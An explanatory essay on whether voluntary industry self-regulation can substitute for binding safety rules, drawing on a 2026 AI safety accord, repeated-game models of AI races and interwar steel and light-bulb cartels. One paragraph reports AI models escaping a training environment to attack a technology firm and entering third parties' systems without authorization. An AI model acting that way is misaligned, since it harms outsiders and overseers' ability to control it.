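# Voluntary industry self-regulation as a substitute for binding government rules on safety

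## What industry self-regulation is, and how to test whether it binds

In industry self-regulation, firms write rules for their own conduct and apply them, either directly or through an industry body, without being legally required to. Advertisers, toy makers and financial firms have done this for years. Self-regulation has also become one of the main forms of safety rules in AI, which raises the old question of whether an industry's own promises can substitute for law.

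On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a safety accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. They undertook, among other things, to control the behaviour of their models and to let an outside auditor check the controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). According to an analysis in the National Law Review, however, the document contains no penalty and does not assign a federal agency to supervise compliance. A company that never hired an auditor might still lose customers or the goodwill of the White House, and much depends on whether the risk of such losses is enough to make companies comply.

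Here, a commitment means a public promise about future conduct. A sanction is any loss that others impose on a firm because it broke a commitment, such as a fine, a court order, expulsion from an association or lost business. A commitment is enforceable if someone other than the promiser can establish a breach and impose a sanction for it. Monitoring means finding out whether a firm does what it promised. A government rule comes from a public authority and is backed by legal penalties.

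### From a company policy to a statute

Self-regulation varies a good deal in strength. Builders in a residential district, for example, might promise not to drill before eight in the morning. In the weakest arrangement, a single builder adopts this as company policy and pins it to the fence. Large firms routinely adopt policies of their own. Business surveys cited in a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD 2001) show that most large multinationals in OECD member countries take part in voluntary initiatives on corporate responsibility. These begin with a code of conduct on matters such as labour relations or corruption, and management systems often help staff to follow it. The counterpart in AI is the safety framework, a published policy in which a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) sets out which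 dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. In each case the firm writes the policy, interprets it and judges its own compliance.

In a joint pledge, competitors all make the same promise, as when every builder in a district agrees not to make noise early in the morning. Each builder then has some assurance that a rival won't use those hours to get ahead, though each still judges its own compliance. The pledge also covers only those who sign it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, along with Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting, but their names are not on the accord.

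A trade association, which represents the firms of one industry, can write a code, inspect its members, and fine or expel those that break it. In the Australian Treasury's *Approaches to promoting and coordinating industry self-regulation*, a government taskforce gives the example of an association known as the CCPA, whose member companies are checked every three years for compliance with its codes. Expulsion hurts a firm only if membership is valuable to it, and an association that depends on its members' fees may be slow to expel them.

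The next step is to put a public authority above the private body. The builders' association would still write the noise code and punish offenders, but the town council would approve the code, inspect the association's files and step in if the association grew lax. A government power to intervene if self-regulation fails is called a backstop. If the law also requires every builder to join, little about the arrangement is voluntary, and it barely counts as self-regulation. A statute is no longer self-regulation, because the council itself bans drilling before eight, sends its own inspectors and can prosecute even a builder that never promised to comply.

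One reason not to go straight to a statute is that the companies that build frontier models understand them in ways that regulators do not, and a law that prescribed every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete, as the National Law Review analysis points out. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry self-regulation*, argue more generally that self-regulation can be an effective and efficient means of social control in at least some contexts, and that economics has largely ignored it.

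The evidence on how often self-regulation works is thinner. The OECD's *Industry Self Regulation* (2015) draws on 23 case studies in fields including advertising, telecommunications, toys and direct selling. Most had not been independently evaluated, and the collection leaves out areas where self-regulation had been ineffective. The cases can show what firms use self-regulation for, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

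### Replacing a rule, or adding to one

Self-regulation supplements government rules when it goes further than the law requires, fills in the law's details, or applies until a law is passed. It is a substitute when it takes the place of a government rule, and it should then meet a higher standard. If a by-law already forbids building work after eight in the evening, a pledge to stop at six does some good even if only half the builders keep it. Without the by-law, that pledge would be the residents' only protection, and half the builders would still be breaking it.

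American governments have used AI companies' promises both as a supplement to binding rules and as a substitute for them. In September 2023 eight companies joined a set of voluntary commitments that seven others had made in July. The White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), presented the promises as a "bridge to government action" and mentioned an executive order in preparation, so they were at least intended as a supplement. Three years later Trump came much closer to using promises as a substitute. On the day of the accord he vowed never to "stifle" the technology and told reporters that the developers had agreed on "self-regulation". He added that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI", according to an earlier version of the same Associated Press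 story. Existing law would thus remain in force, but he offered no new safety rules.

The wording of a voluntary promise does not settle whether it is a bridge to binding rules or a substitute for them. The accord's signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. If Congress does so, the accord will have been a bridge.

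There is some historical evidence that governments will act, but not much. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* examines private actors who coordinated, with minimal government involvement, on issues without an obvious link to profit. It found only six cases somewhat similar to AI development and concluded that governments usually step in after the first private effort. Two of the six are the actions of Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939 and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the risks of genetic engineering. Neither was an agreement among competing firms, so the pattern may not apply to industry self-regulation.

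The prospect of government action also helps explain why firms make promises. The same study lists it among the factors that make self-governance more likely, and the taskforce in the Australian Treasury text names the wish to "head off" government regulation as one reason for an industry to regulate itself. Self-regulation is forestalling when it makes a government rule less likely, later or weaker. (This differs from federal preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides the laws of US states, whatever the industry has promised.) If a promise made for this purpose succeeds, the threat that gave the firms a reason to keep it may fade.

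### When the harm falls on outsiders

The OECD's case studies concern consumers, who have some power over sellers. A person who buys a bad kettle can return it, complain to friends and choose another brand next time, all of which hurts the seller. Firms therefore have the other motive that the Australian taskforce mentions, which is to raise consumer confidence and so boost sales. Technical standards arose from similar motives. Firms have traditionally developed them for "technical advances or market promotion", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Public Role for the Private Sector*, and trade associations have long promoted good design among their members.

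Safety is often different, because much of the harm falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. The family next to the building site did not hire the builder and cannot switch to another. The builder's client may even gain from the early drilling, since the house is ready sooner. Economists call such harm an externality. Competition does not correct it, and can make it worse if careful firms have to charge more than careless ones.

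AI developers have already caused harm of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of their training environment during an exercise and joined a large group of other AI agents in attacking Hugging Face, a technology firm. The attack lasted for days before anyone knew of it, and Hugging Face itself raised the alarm, according to *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion article in Common Dreams. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered third parties' systems without authorization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that frontier developers make unsafe decisions and the American people bear the consequences.

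A firm that harms outsiders may still bear some of the cost, because customers may avoid a developer with a record of accidents, and an outsider who can prove damage may be able to sue. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and requires a victim who knows whom to blame, and the damages from a large enough disaster could exceed everything the company owns. Liability also depends on law, so an industry that relies on the courts to make its promises credible has not shown that it can do without government.

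### Five questions

Whether a promise binds depends on particular features that one can check. Five questions cover most of them:

1. Is it clear from the text what counts as a breach?
2. Can anyone outside the firm observe a breach?
3. Does anyone outside the firm decide whether a breach has occurred?
4. Does the violator lose more than it gains?
5. Can the firm rewrite the promise alone?

For a promise that binds, the answer to the first four questions is yes and the answer to the fifth is no, though each answer is a matter of degree. Conviction or habit may well lead a firm to keep a promise that fails every question, but the test is meant for when keeping the promise becomes expensive.

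Small differences in wording affect how easily a commitment can be checked. The accord lists what companies "should" do and asks for "robust" controls, but honest readers could disagree about whether a given control is robust. Some of the dated commitments that the White House announced on 3 December 2026 are easier to check. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, so after that date it will be clear whether each company has complied. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027, and a company that misses that date can still truthfully say that it aimed to meet it.

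A clear promise is of little use if outsiders can't see when a company breaks it. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". If a rival with its own experts and models can't tell, ordinary customers are unlikely to be able to.

Outsiders who can detect a breach may still have no say in whether it was justified. Outside auditors can make that judgement, but their independence varies, and a company that picks and pays its own auditor keeps some influence over the findings. The gain from a breach is often just the cost of compliance that the firm avoids. OpenAI reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". A firm that had promised such a pause and skipped it would have avoided that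 cost, and the sanction has to outweigh that gain after allowing for the chance that nobody discovers the breach.

The answer to the last question can override the answers to the other four. A firm that may change its policy on its own authority never needs to break it, because it can lower the standard first. Some freedom to revise is sensible where the technology changes quickly, but it matters who else has to agree to a change and how much notice outsiders get.

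A builder's promise about early drilling shows how the questions work together. "No drilling before eight" is specific enough to test, but "we start at a considerate hour" is not. Breaches are easy to observe because the whole street can hear a drill. Complaints get an independent decision if they go to a panel that the builders' association does not control, but not if they go to the site manager. If an early start is worth $400 a day to the builder and one early start in four leads to a $1,000 fine, the expected fine is $250, so drilling at seven still pays. To change that, the fine would have to exceed $1,600, or the panel would have to fine more than two early starts in five. And if the promise is only a notice on the builder's own fence, the builder can change it overnight.

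Firms have built arrangements that do well on several of these questions. Interwar cartels are a useful comparison because their members, though rivals, set up real systems to police one another. A cartel is an agreement among independent firms to limit competition, for example by fixing prices or output quotas. *Monopoly Menace* (Hewitt, 2024) cites estimates that by the eve of the Second World War more than 1,000 such agreements regulated nearly half of world trade. Cartels differ from safety promises in one important respect. They protected their members' profits, so the firms harmed by a breach were parties to the agreement and had strong reason to pursue the violator, whereas a safety promise protects a public that is not a party to it.

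## Why firms keep or break a joint promise

Companies cannot sue one another for breaking a pledge that has no legal force. If they keep it anyway, it is probably because they would lose more later by breaking it than they would gain now. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange about this difficulty between two AI executives at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would back a pause if all his competitors joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh ask why coordination is so hard, a question economists first studied in cartels.

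### The arithmetic of compliance

George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels are unstable because each member can raise its profits by secretly undercutting the agreed price. Later theorists replied that the same firms compete repeatedly, so a firm that cheats may lose the future profits of cooperating. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews both arguments and finds some support for each, since many cartels collapse within a year and others last for decades.

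Game theorists call this situation a repeated game. Suppose each firm earns a profit of C in every period when all of them comply. A firm that cheats while the others comply earns D. Once the others find out, the agreement collapses for good, and every firm earns P per period from then on. A firm values a dollar in the next period at d dollars now, where d lies between 0 and 1 and is high for a patient firm that expects to stay in business.

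A firm that always complies earns C + dC + d²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − d). A firm that cheats gets D now and P ever after, which is worth D + dP/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good if

d ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

Let C = 10, D = 16 and P = 6. (The profits, costs and probabilities in this and later examples are invented.) A firm that cheats then gains 6 at once and loses 4 in every later period, so d must be at least 6/10, or 0.6.

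So far the other firms always notice a breach within one period. If they notice only with probability p per period, the cheat can go on taking D until they do. The value of cheating, V, is then

V = D + d[pP/(1 − d) + (1 − p)V].

The bracket contains the two things that can happen next: the agreement collapses, or the firm is still cheating unnoticed. Solving for V and requiring that compliance be worth at least as much gives

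d ≥ (D − C)/((D − C) + p(C − P)).

With a one-in-four chance of detection, d has to be at least 6/(6 + 0.25 × 4), or about 0.86, for a firm to keep the promise. A firm with a d of 0.8 would therefore break it, although it would keep it if the others always noticed a breach.

Poor information also produces false alarms. When a cartel's members see the market price fall, they may not know whether somebody cheated or demand was weak. In a model by Edward Green and Robert Porter that Levenstein and Suslow describe, the members start a price war either way, because if they waited for proof, a member could always cheat and blame weak demand.

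### When collapse is good for business

A safety pact usually costs its members money, because they pay for tests and release products later. They therefore save money if the pact collapses, whereas members of a cartel lose the extra profits it brought them.

Suppose a developer earns 10 when everyone takes the agreed precautions, 13 when it alone skips them, and 11 when everyone skips them. The condition now requires d to be at least (13 − 10)/(13 − 11), which is 1.5, but d cannot exceed 1. Even perfectly patient developers with perfect monitoring would not keep this pact, because they earn more when everyone skips the precautions than when everyone takes them.

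The threat of a government rule can change that. If collapse has an even chance of bringing a rule that costs each firm 12 per period, the expected profit after collapse falls from 11 to 5. The promise then holds if d is at least 0.375, compared with 0.6 for the cartel. For a firm with a d of 0.9, even a one-in-nine chance of the rule would be enough.

In this example the firms keep their promise only because they fear the rule that the promise is supposed to replace. That threat works only if they believe it and can avert it by complying. If the government convinces them that it will never regulate, the threshold goes back to 1.5. The threshold is also 1.5 if the rule is equally likely whether or not they comply, because that takes 6 off all three profits, leaving 4, 7 and 5.

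Other things can make joint safety pay:

- **Liability.** If skipping precautions costs a firm 2 per period in expected damages, D falls to 11 and P to 9, and d need only reach 0.5. At 3 per period, cheating gains nothing.
- **Shared reputation.** When customers can't tell careful firms from careless ones, an accident at one firm may drive them away from all. This lowers P in the same way as liability does, though only for accidents that become public.
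- **Customers who can tell.** If buyers recognise a safe product and will pay more for it, C rises relative to D. Each firm then has a reason to be careful on its own, and the pact matters mainly as a common standard.
- **Shared safety work.** *Who's Driving?* (2025), a formal study of competition among AI developers, argues that joint investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part, so that cooperating can pay better than defecting.

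Punishment also falls on different people in a cartel and a safety pact. A price war costs the cartel's members money and gives customers cheaper goods. If the members of a safety pact respond to a breach by dropping their own precautions, they hurt the cheat by putting the public in more danger, and they do the same damage if they wrongly believe someone has cheated. A fine would target the cheat more precisely, but the members need a way to collect it.

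### What makes a pact fragile

Agreement is harder among many firms. In Levenstein and Suslow's textbook case, n firms share a monopoly profit equally, and a firm that cheats can take all of it for one period, after which profits fall to zero. The condition then becomes d ≥ 1 − 1/n, so two firms need a d of at least 0.5 and ten need at least 0.9. A small group can also watch its members more easily. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) makes this point about AI developers, and adds that small numbers do not remove the cost of setting up and verifying each deal.

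Differences between firms matter too, because the condition has to hold for every member. In the cartel example, a firm that could gain a large lead by cheating might earn 22, where the others would earn 16, so it would need a d of 0.75 to comply. A dominant firm can sometimes make smaller ones comply, but they may be unable to punish it for cheating.

Laboratory evidence suggests that firms that are behind may be harder to hold to a joint promise. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose the unsafe option more often when they lagged, and also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. In a game of this type, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the safe option moves a player forward by 1 and costs money, while the unsafe option moves the player forward by 1.5 and adds to their risk of a setback. The unsafe option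 pays more in every round, whatever the other player does, so the later risk is the only reason to avoid it. People playing such a game have far less at stake than a company does, so the experiment is better evidence that the tendency exists than of how strong it is.

New entrants can undo an agreement they never joined. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) recount in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* how three French mobile operators avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012. The three then launched low-cost brands to protect their market share. An AI company that enters the market without signing a safety agreement avoids the cost of the agreed precautions, and the signatories have to compete with it.

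A joint promise is hardest to keep in a race where a single lead decides the outcome. The repeated-game result depends on the other firms being able to take back what the cheat gained. Suppose that cheating in the cartel example gives a firm a lasting advantage, so that it earns 12 after the collapse while its rivals earn 6. The threshold for that firm is then 6/4, or 1.5, so it will cheat however patient it is. If the winner takes the whole market, there may be no later period in which rivals can punish it.

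### Staying out, and joining for the label

A developer that stays out of a safety pact can free ride on it. Its rivals move more slowly, and it benefits if their care lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists free riding among the obstacles to cooperation on AI safety, and also claims that a company cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. The repeated game gives a little more reason for hope, since a company's promise can be credible if the pact's collapse would hurt the company enough.

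A careless firm may do better still by joining. Customers and officials often can't see how careful a firm is, so they may treat membership as a sign of care. Suppose membership is worth 2 per period to any firm. A careful firm already does the required work, so it joins and gains 2. A careless firm would have to spend 5 to comply, so it would stay out if it had to do the work. If nobody checks, it can join, spend nothing and gain 2 as well.

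The label may even be worth more to a careless firm, which has a poor record to hide. The threat of expulsion does little to keep such a firm out, because losing the label would leave it about where it started. It risks a real loss only if the association can fine it or if the exposure would do lasting damage to its reputation. As more careless firms join, outsiders can infer less from membership, and careful firms have less reason to pay for it.

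*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes such a firm in a formal model. Two developers race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. In each round, a developer either pays for precautions or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. One that always skips them may lose everything in a disaster, with a probability that the researchers vary. Before the race, the two can agree to take precautions, but the agreement takes effect only if both accept. If a developer signs and then skips the precautions, the other developer or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty. One that openly declines to sign faces no penalty. In a population of 100, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, rather than calculating as they do in the repeated game.

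Without an agreement or a penalty, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. If that risk is below one in three, skipping precautions is better for the two developers, both individually and together. If it is above about 78 percent, developers take precautions. In between, they tend to skip precautions, although they would do better if both took them. Punishing everyone who takes risks reduces the problem in this middle range, but it can also suppress risk-taking where the risk is low and speed is worthwhile.

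Voluntary agreements do better in the model. When the risk is low, most developers decline to sign and openly take the risk. In the lower part of the middle range, the most common strategy is to sign, comply and punish partners that cheat. Developers that sign and cheat can survive when punishing them costs the punisher a lot. A milder kind of free rider keeps its own promise but leaves the punishing to others.

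This is a real argument for self-regulation, especially where a regulator can't tell how dangerous a technology is. But the model assumes that a firm can see when its partner breaks the promise and can slow that partner down in response. A pledge usually gives firms neither ability. Han and colleagues suggest securing compliance with legal contracts, which would mean relying on the courts again. The model also counts only the careless developer's lost gains from a disaster, not the harm to bystanders, so a risk that is worth taking in the model might not be worth taking for the public.

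### When a disaster would ruin every developer

Several models from 2026 assume that a disaster would hit every developer, whoever caused it. Firms then have a selfish reason for joint restraint, because the collapse of a pact might hurt them more than the precautions do.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. As the number of firms grows, they shift resources towards speed. Above a critical number, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because dropping out would give up the chance of winning without protecting them from a disaster. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over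 safety* adds that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and that a firm may want industry-wide rules because they reduce the pressure to keep up.

One firm's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule would, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). In the paper's model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI models more capable. A faster developer is more likely to win the commercial prize but bears only a third of the danger its speed adds. When they race, each uses half its computing power for this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would cut that chance to 6 percent. If only one developer adopts the rule's pace, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent,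 and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

The 75 percent is a scenario, not an estimate. Gan also runs the model at 25 percent, where racing remains faster than the common rule, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. The comparison between restraint by one and restraint by all is more useful than the exact figures.

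Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. However, the developers in the model choose one research share for the whole period and can't change it when a rival cheats, so the model leaves out the threat of retaliation that keeps firms to their promises in a repeated game. It shows how strong the temptation to cheat is, but not whether retaliation would overcome it.

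Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reintroduce retaliation in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both face a growing risk of a disaster that ends their profits forever. The firms can "pace", or advance only as fast as safety does, and each threatens to race forever if the other stops pacing. As long as the risk is not so high that this threat loses credibility, joint pacing can last if and only if it is at least as profitable for each firm as joint racing (C ≥ P in the notation above). D doesn't matter here because each firm sees the other's moves at once, so a firm that cheats has no time to profit.

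The model also gives the level of risk at which this happens. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, a the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and b the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If the disaster rate, suitably averaged over a race, is below (1 − g)(a − b), the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger, and in the main version of the model, firms that start level cannot maintain lasting joint restraint. If the rate is above (1 − g)a, permanent racing is unstable, because a firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival does not.

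In between, each firm does best by matching the other's choice to pace or race. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. Here a joint pledge could lead both firms to pace without any government threat, by giving each a reason to expect restraint from the other. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so they may still race when the danger is greater than the public would accept.

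The threat of retaliation works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing, and developers can keep their newest models inside the company for months. If keeping pace with safety means developing at half of full speed, a firm that breaks the promise and hides its models for six months can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone reacts. Retaliation does not erase that lead. So in the middle range of risk, where racing would be a credible response to a breach, firms keep pacing only if breaches are detected quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay.

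Faster detection does not always help firms keep a promise, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop for good but can't be sure their rival is rational enough ever to do so. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes, while if it is moderate, they may both stop at once or both keep racing. Each would still rather wait for the other to stop first, and better monitoring makes waiting more attractive. A modest improvement can therefore break an agreement to stop at once, which becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

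## How interwar cartels policed their members

Between the two world wars, rival firms in dozens of industries counted each other's output and fined cartel members that broke the rules. Nobody knows exactly how many such arrangements existed. *Monopoly Menace* gives figures of about 114 international agreements before the First World War and more than 1,000 by the eve of the Second. It calls this a more than hundredfold rise, but the increase is roughly ninefold. It also puts the agreements' share of world trade at nearly half, while other estimates for the 1930s run from 30 to 40 percent.

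All these counts are rough, partly because business people avoided the word "cartel" and preferred names such as convention, institute or entente. Experts in different countries also disagreed about what the word covered. Many agreements were secret, and the US Tariff Commission complained in 1938 that secrecy prevented any analysis of what the steel cartel covered or how well it worked. An agreement could also exist on paper but control very little.

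Estimates of a cartel's market share can depend heavily on the date, as they do for steel. Kaiser, in *Creating cartels*, writes that interwar cartels eventually controlled 90 percent of world steel production and trade. The steel pact of 1926 started out much smaller. Its members fixed their final shares for a yearly output of 29.3 million tons, about a quarter of 1929 world output, which was 122 million tons according to Berger (1995), in *Les effets de la grande crise sur les relations franco-allemandes*. A share near 90 percent is plausible only for the later 1930s, after British and American producers had joined.

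### How the steel cartel worked

Steelmakers from Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg founded the International Steel Cartel on 30 September 1926. Steelworks in the Saar, a German region then under League of Nations administration, had a separate quota. Barbezat explains in *International Cooperation and Domestic Cartel Control* that the cartel's executive committee estimated every quarter how much steel the members should produce, and that each national group had a fixed percentage of that total.

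The starting point was a yearly output of 25,278,000 tons. Germany had 40.45 percent of it, France 31.89, Belgium 12.57, Luxembourg 8.55 and the Saar 6.54. Germany's share would rise with total output, up to 43.18 percent.

The groups set these percentages after months of bargaining, which Barthel reconstructs in *Emile Mayrisch et le pacte international de l'acier des années vingt* from the archives of the Luxembourg steelmaker Arbed. Émile Mayrisch, who ran Arbed and became the cartel's first president, wanted the quotas to reflect capacity as well as past output, because Luxembourg's works had just added about 200,000 tons of capacity. The other groups refused. Quotas based on past output hold back firms that have just expanded, while quotas based on capacity reward firms for building furnaces that nobody needs. The groups compromised by basing the basic shares on past output and giving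 certain groups first claim on the next four million tons of growth.

The steel cartel enforced its quotas through payments. Members paid one dollar into a common fund for every ton of crude steel they made. A group that exceeded its quarterly quota owed four dollars for each extra ton, and a group that fell short received two dollars for each missing ton, up to a tenth of its quota. The one-dollar payment was due monthly, according to Berger, so every group had to account for its tonnage regularly, whether or not anyone suspected it of cheating. The cartel also held members' money before anyone broke a rule. It had no large inspectorate. Interwar cartels typically had small secretariats staffed by company employees, as Kaiser notes, and relied on their members' figures.

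Members also bargained over the size of the fine. During the German slump of the winter of 1925–26, Fritz Thyssen, the Ruhr industrialist who had proposed the pact, wanted to raise it from four dollars to five. Many French and Belgian steelmakers also wanted a heavy fine, because they expected to fall short of their quotas. Mayrisch expected to exceed his, since he was about to replace old furnaces with much larger ones, so he argued for a fine that would deter a small works but that a large one could sometimes afford. By the summer of 1926 German demand had recovered, and most German firms stopped asking for severe penalties once they saw they might have to pay them. The fine stayed at four dollars. Mayrisch also got the payment for falling short cut from four dollars to two, so that badly equipped works could not survive on money from the fund.

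### A fine that firms could afford to pay

The starting output was 6,319,500 tons per quarter, and the German quota was 40.45 percent of that, or about 2,556,000 tons. If German works exceeded their quota by 10 percent, they owed four dollars on each of about 256,000 excess tons, or $1.02 million. If they fell 10 percent short, they received about $511,000, and cutting output further brought them nothing more.

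A steelmaker deciding whether to produce one more ton above its quota would compare the fine with the profit on that ton. If the ton sold for six dollars more than the extra cost of making it, the firm could pay the four-dollar fine and still be two dollars better off. A large modern works had more reason than a small one to exceed its quota and pay the fine, because it had heavy fixed costs and running at full capacity made every ton cheaper.

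The German group soon paid large fines for exceeding its quota. Barthel reports that payments into the fund came to $1.3 million in the cartel's first three months. If all of that was fines at four dollars a ton, it represents 325,000 tons above quota.

Historians disagree about why the German group exceeded its quota. According to Barthel, demand inside Germany revived so strongly that domestic deliveries alone used up the quota, and export orders added to the excess. Barbezat attributes the German penalties to growing export demand and finds that they were smaller than newspapers reported at the time. The two accounts partly concern different years. Barthel describes the first months, while Barbezat's evidence includes the period after 1928, when the Germans had a separate export quota and paid large penalties for exceeding it. In both accounts, the German group broke its quota openly.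 The other members easily detected the breach but could not agree on how to respond.

The obvious remedy was a larger German quota, but France, Belgium and Luxembourg would not give up any of theirs. In February 1927 the German group came close to leaving. *The Iron Pact* (Otago Daily Times, 1927), a cable from Paris, reported that the Germans had withdrawn their resignations after the quotas were revised and had promised to limit their exports to France. According to Barthel, who had the minutes of the meetings, the members instead raised everyone's quota by deliberately setting the quarterly totals too high, and gradually reduced the German penalties.

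Daniel Barbezat's *Cooperation and Rivalry in the International Steel Cartel, 1926–1933* (1989) gives the reduced rates. A general scale from 1928 charged one dollar a ton for output up to 7.5 percent above quota, two dollars between 7.5 and 10 percent, and the old rate of four dollars above 10 percent. Another scale, apparently for the German group, charged one dollar up to 28 percent above quota, two dollars up to 30.8 percent, and four dollars above that. The table applies all three sets of rates to the German quota of 2,556,000 tons. It assumes that each rate applied only to the tons within its band, and that the German group paid one dollar from the first excess ton. If the first 7.5 percent was free, the amounts in the last row would be even lower.

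| Rates | Fine at 10 percent above quota | Fine at 20 percent above quota |
|---|---|---|
| Original rates, 1926 | $1.02 million | $2.04 million |
| General scale, 1928 | $0.32 million | $1.34 million |
| Scale apparently for the German group | $0.26 million | $0.51 million |

The other groups received less money under the new rates, but they accepted them because they would have lost more if Germany had left. The fines were part of a larger exchange in which Luxembourg and Lorraine could sell a fixed tonnage in Germany, and Arbed had a private agreement to send up to 200,000 tons of semi-finished steel to its German plants with half the customs duty refunded. These side agreements depended on the cartel, and Barthel argues that they were the reason Mayrisch joined a cartel he did not believe in. By 1929 his firm was also receiving money from the fund, even though it exceeded its quota.

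The steel cartel continued after it had stopped limiting output because the steel leaders agreed that the appearance of a settlement was better than none. They were embarrassed to admit failure in public and feared that the ministries in Paris and Berlin would take over the negotiations again. An outsider who knew only that the cartel met regularly, set quotas and collected fines could easily have concluded that it was working.

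*Cooperation and Rivalry in the International Steel Cartel, 1926–1933* concludes that the cartel failed to fix its members' shares of production but succeeded in limiting trade between them. That protected each country's home market, where producers could then run their own national cartels.

### From production quotas to export quotas

Several attempts to control sales as well as output failed. In December 1927, talks on joint sales offices collapsed when the Belgian group and the other members were only 10,000 tons apart. In 1929, with the agreement about to expire, the French refused any increase in the German quota, and the Germans refused to continue under the old one. The members extended the agreement for five months because they had nothing to replace it with.

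In January 1930 the cartel set up provisional sales offices for exports. The works or their national associations still made the sales but sent the offices weekly reports on contracts and deliveries. The offices then told each group how much it could still sell, and a group that had sold ahead of the others had to withdraw from the market until they caught up. This system let the cartel monitor its members much more closely than quarterly output figures did, and correct an overrun within weeks instead of charging for it afterwards.

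The depression overwhelmed the steel cartel anyway. According to Berger, steel output fell from 16.2 million tons in 1929 to 5.8 million in 1932 in the German customs area, and from 9.8 million to 5.6 million in France. Falling demand made each order more valuable to the steelworks that won it. Time reported that producers in Britain and Poland, which were outside the cartel, took business from its members. The agreement broke down in 1931 after Belgian firms sold steel abroad at dumping prices.

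The same four countries tried again in 1933 with the International Steel Export Cartel, which did not limit production. It consisted of separate cartels for individual products, each of which set export quotas and prices for the national groups. Members no longer paid a penalty when more building at home raised their output, which had been a constant grievance under the old pact. The cartel also signed exclusive agreements with merchants in the main importing countries, so a member that wanted to undercut the others had fewer merchants to sell through. British producers joined in 1935 and American ones in 1938. Barbezat finds that cooperation was closer between 1933 and the war than at any earlier time, and that the agreements with importers raised members' export prices.

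Ernst Poensgen, who led the German group, later called the 1926 production agreement "ineffective". His *Hitler and the Ruhr Industrialists* nevertheless credits its meetings with creating the trust on which the export cartel rested. He wrote from memory in 1945, in defence of himself and his colleagues, so his stories of friendship across borders need some caution. The export cartel indisputably lasted longer than the production agreement, but exports were also easier to control than production.

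An international quota also depended on each national group's control over its own firms. German steel was highly concentrated, with one company, the Vereinigte Stahlwerke, making about 40 percent of it, and the industry had long experience of domestic cartels. According to Barbezat (1996), in *The Comptoir Sidérurgique de France, 1930–1939*, the French industry was less suited to collusion, and its steel cartels could not police their own members effectively. A French delegate who accepted a quota for his group therefore might not be able to make its firms comply.

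### The 1,000-hour light bulb

Steel quotas limited how much a firm could sell, but the light-bulb cartel Phoebus also regulated the product itself, which makes it a closer parallel to a safety standard. The main bulb makers, including Osram in Germany, Philips in the Netherlands and the Compagnie des Lampes in France, founded it in December 1924 and ran it through a company in Geneva. The American firm General Electric took part through foreign affiliates. Besides dividing up markets, the members agreed that an ordinary household bulb should burn for 1,000 hours.

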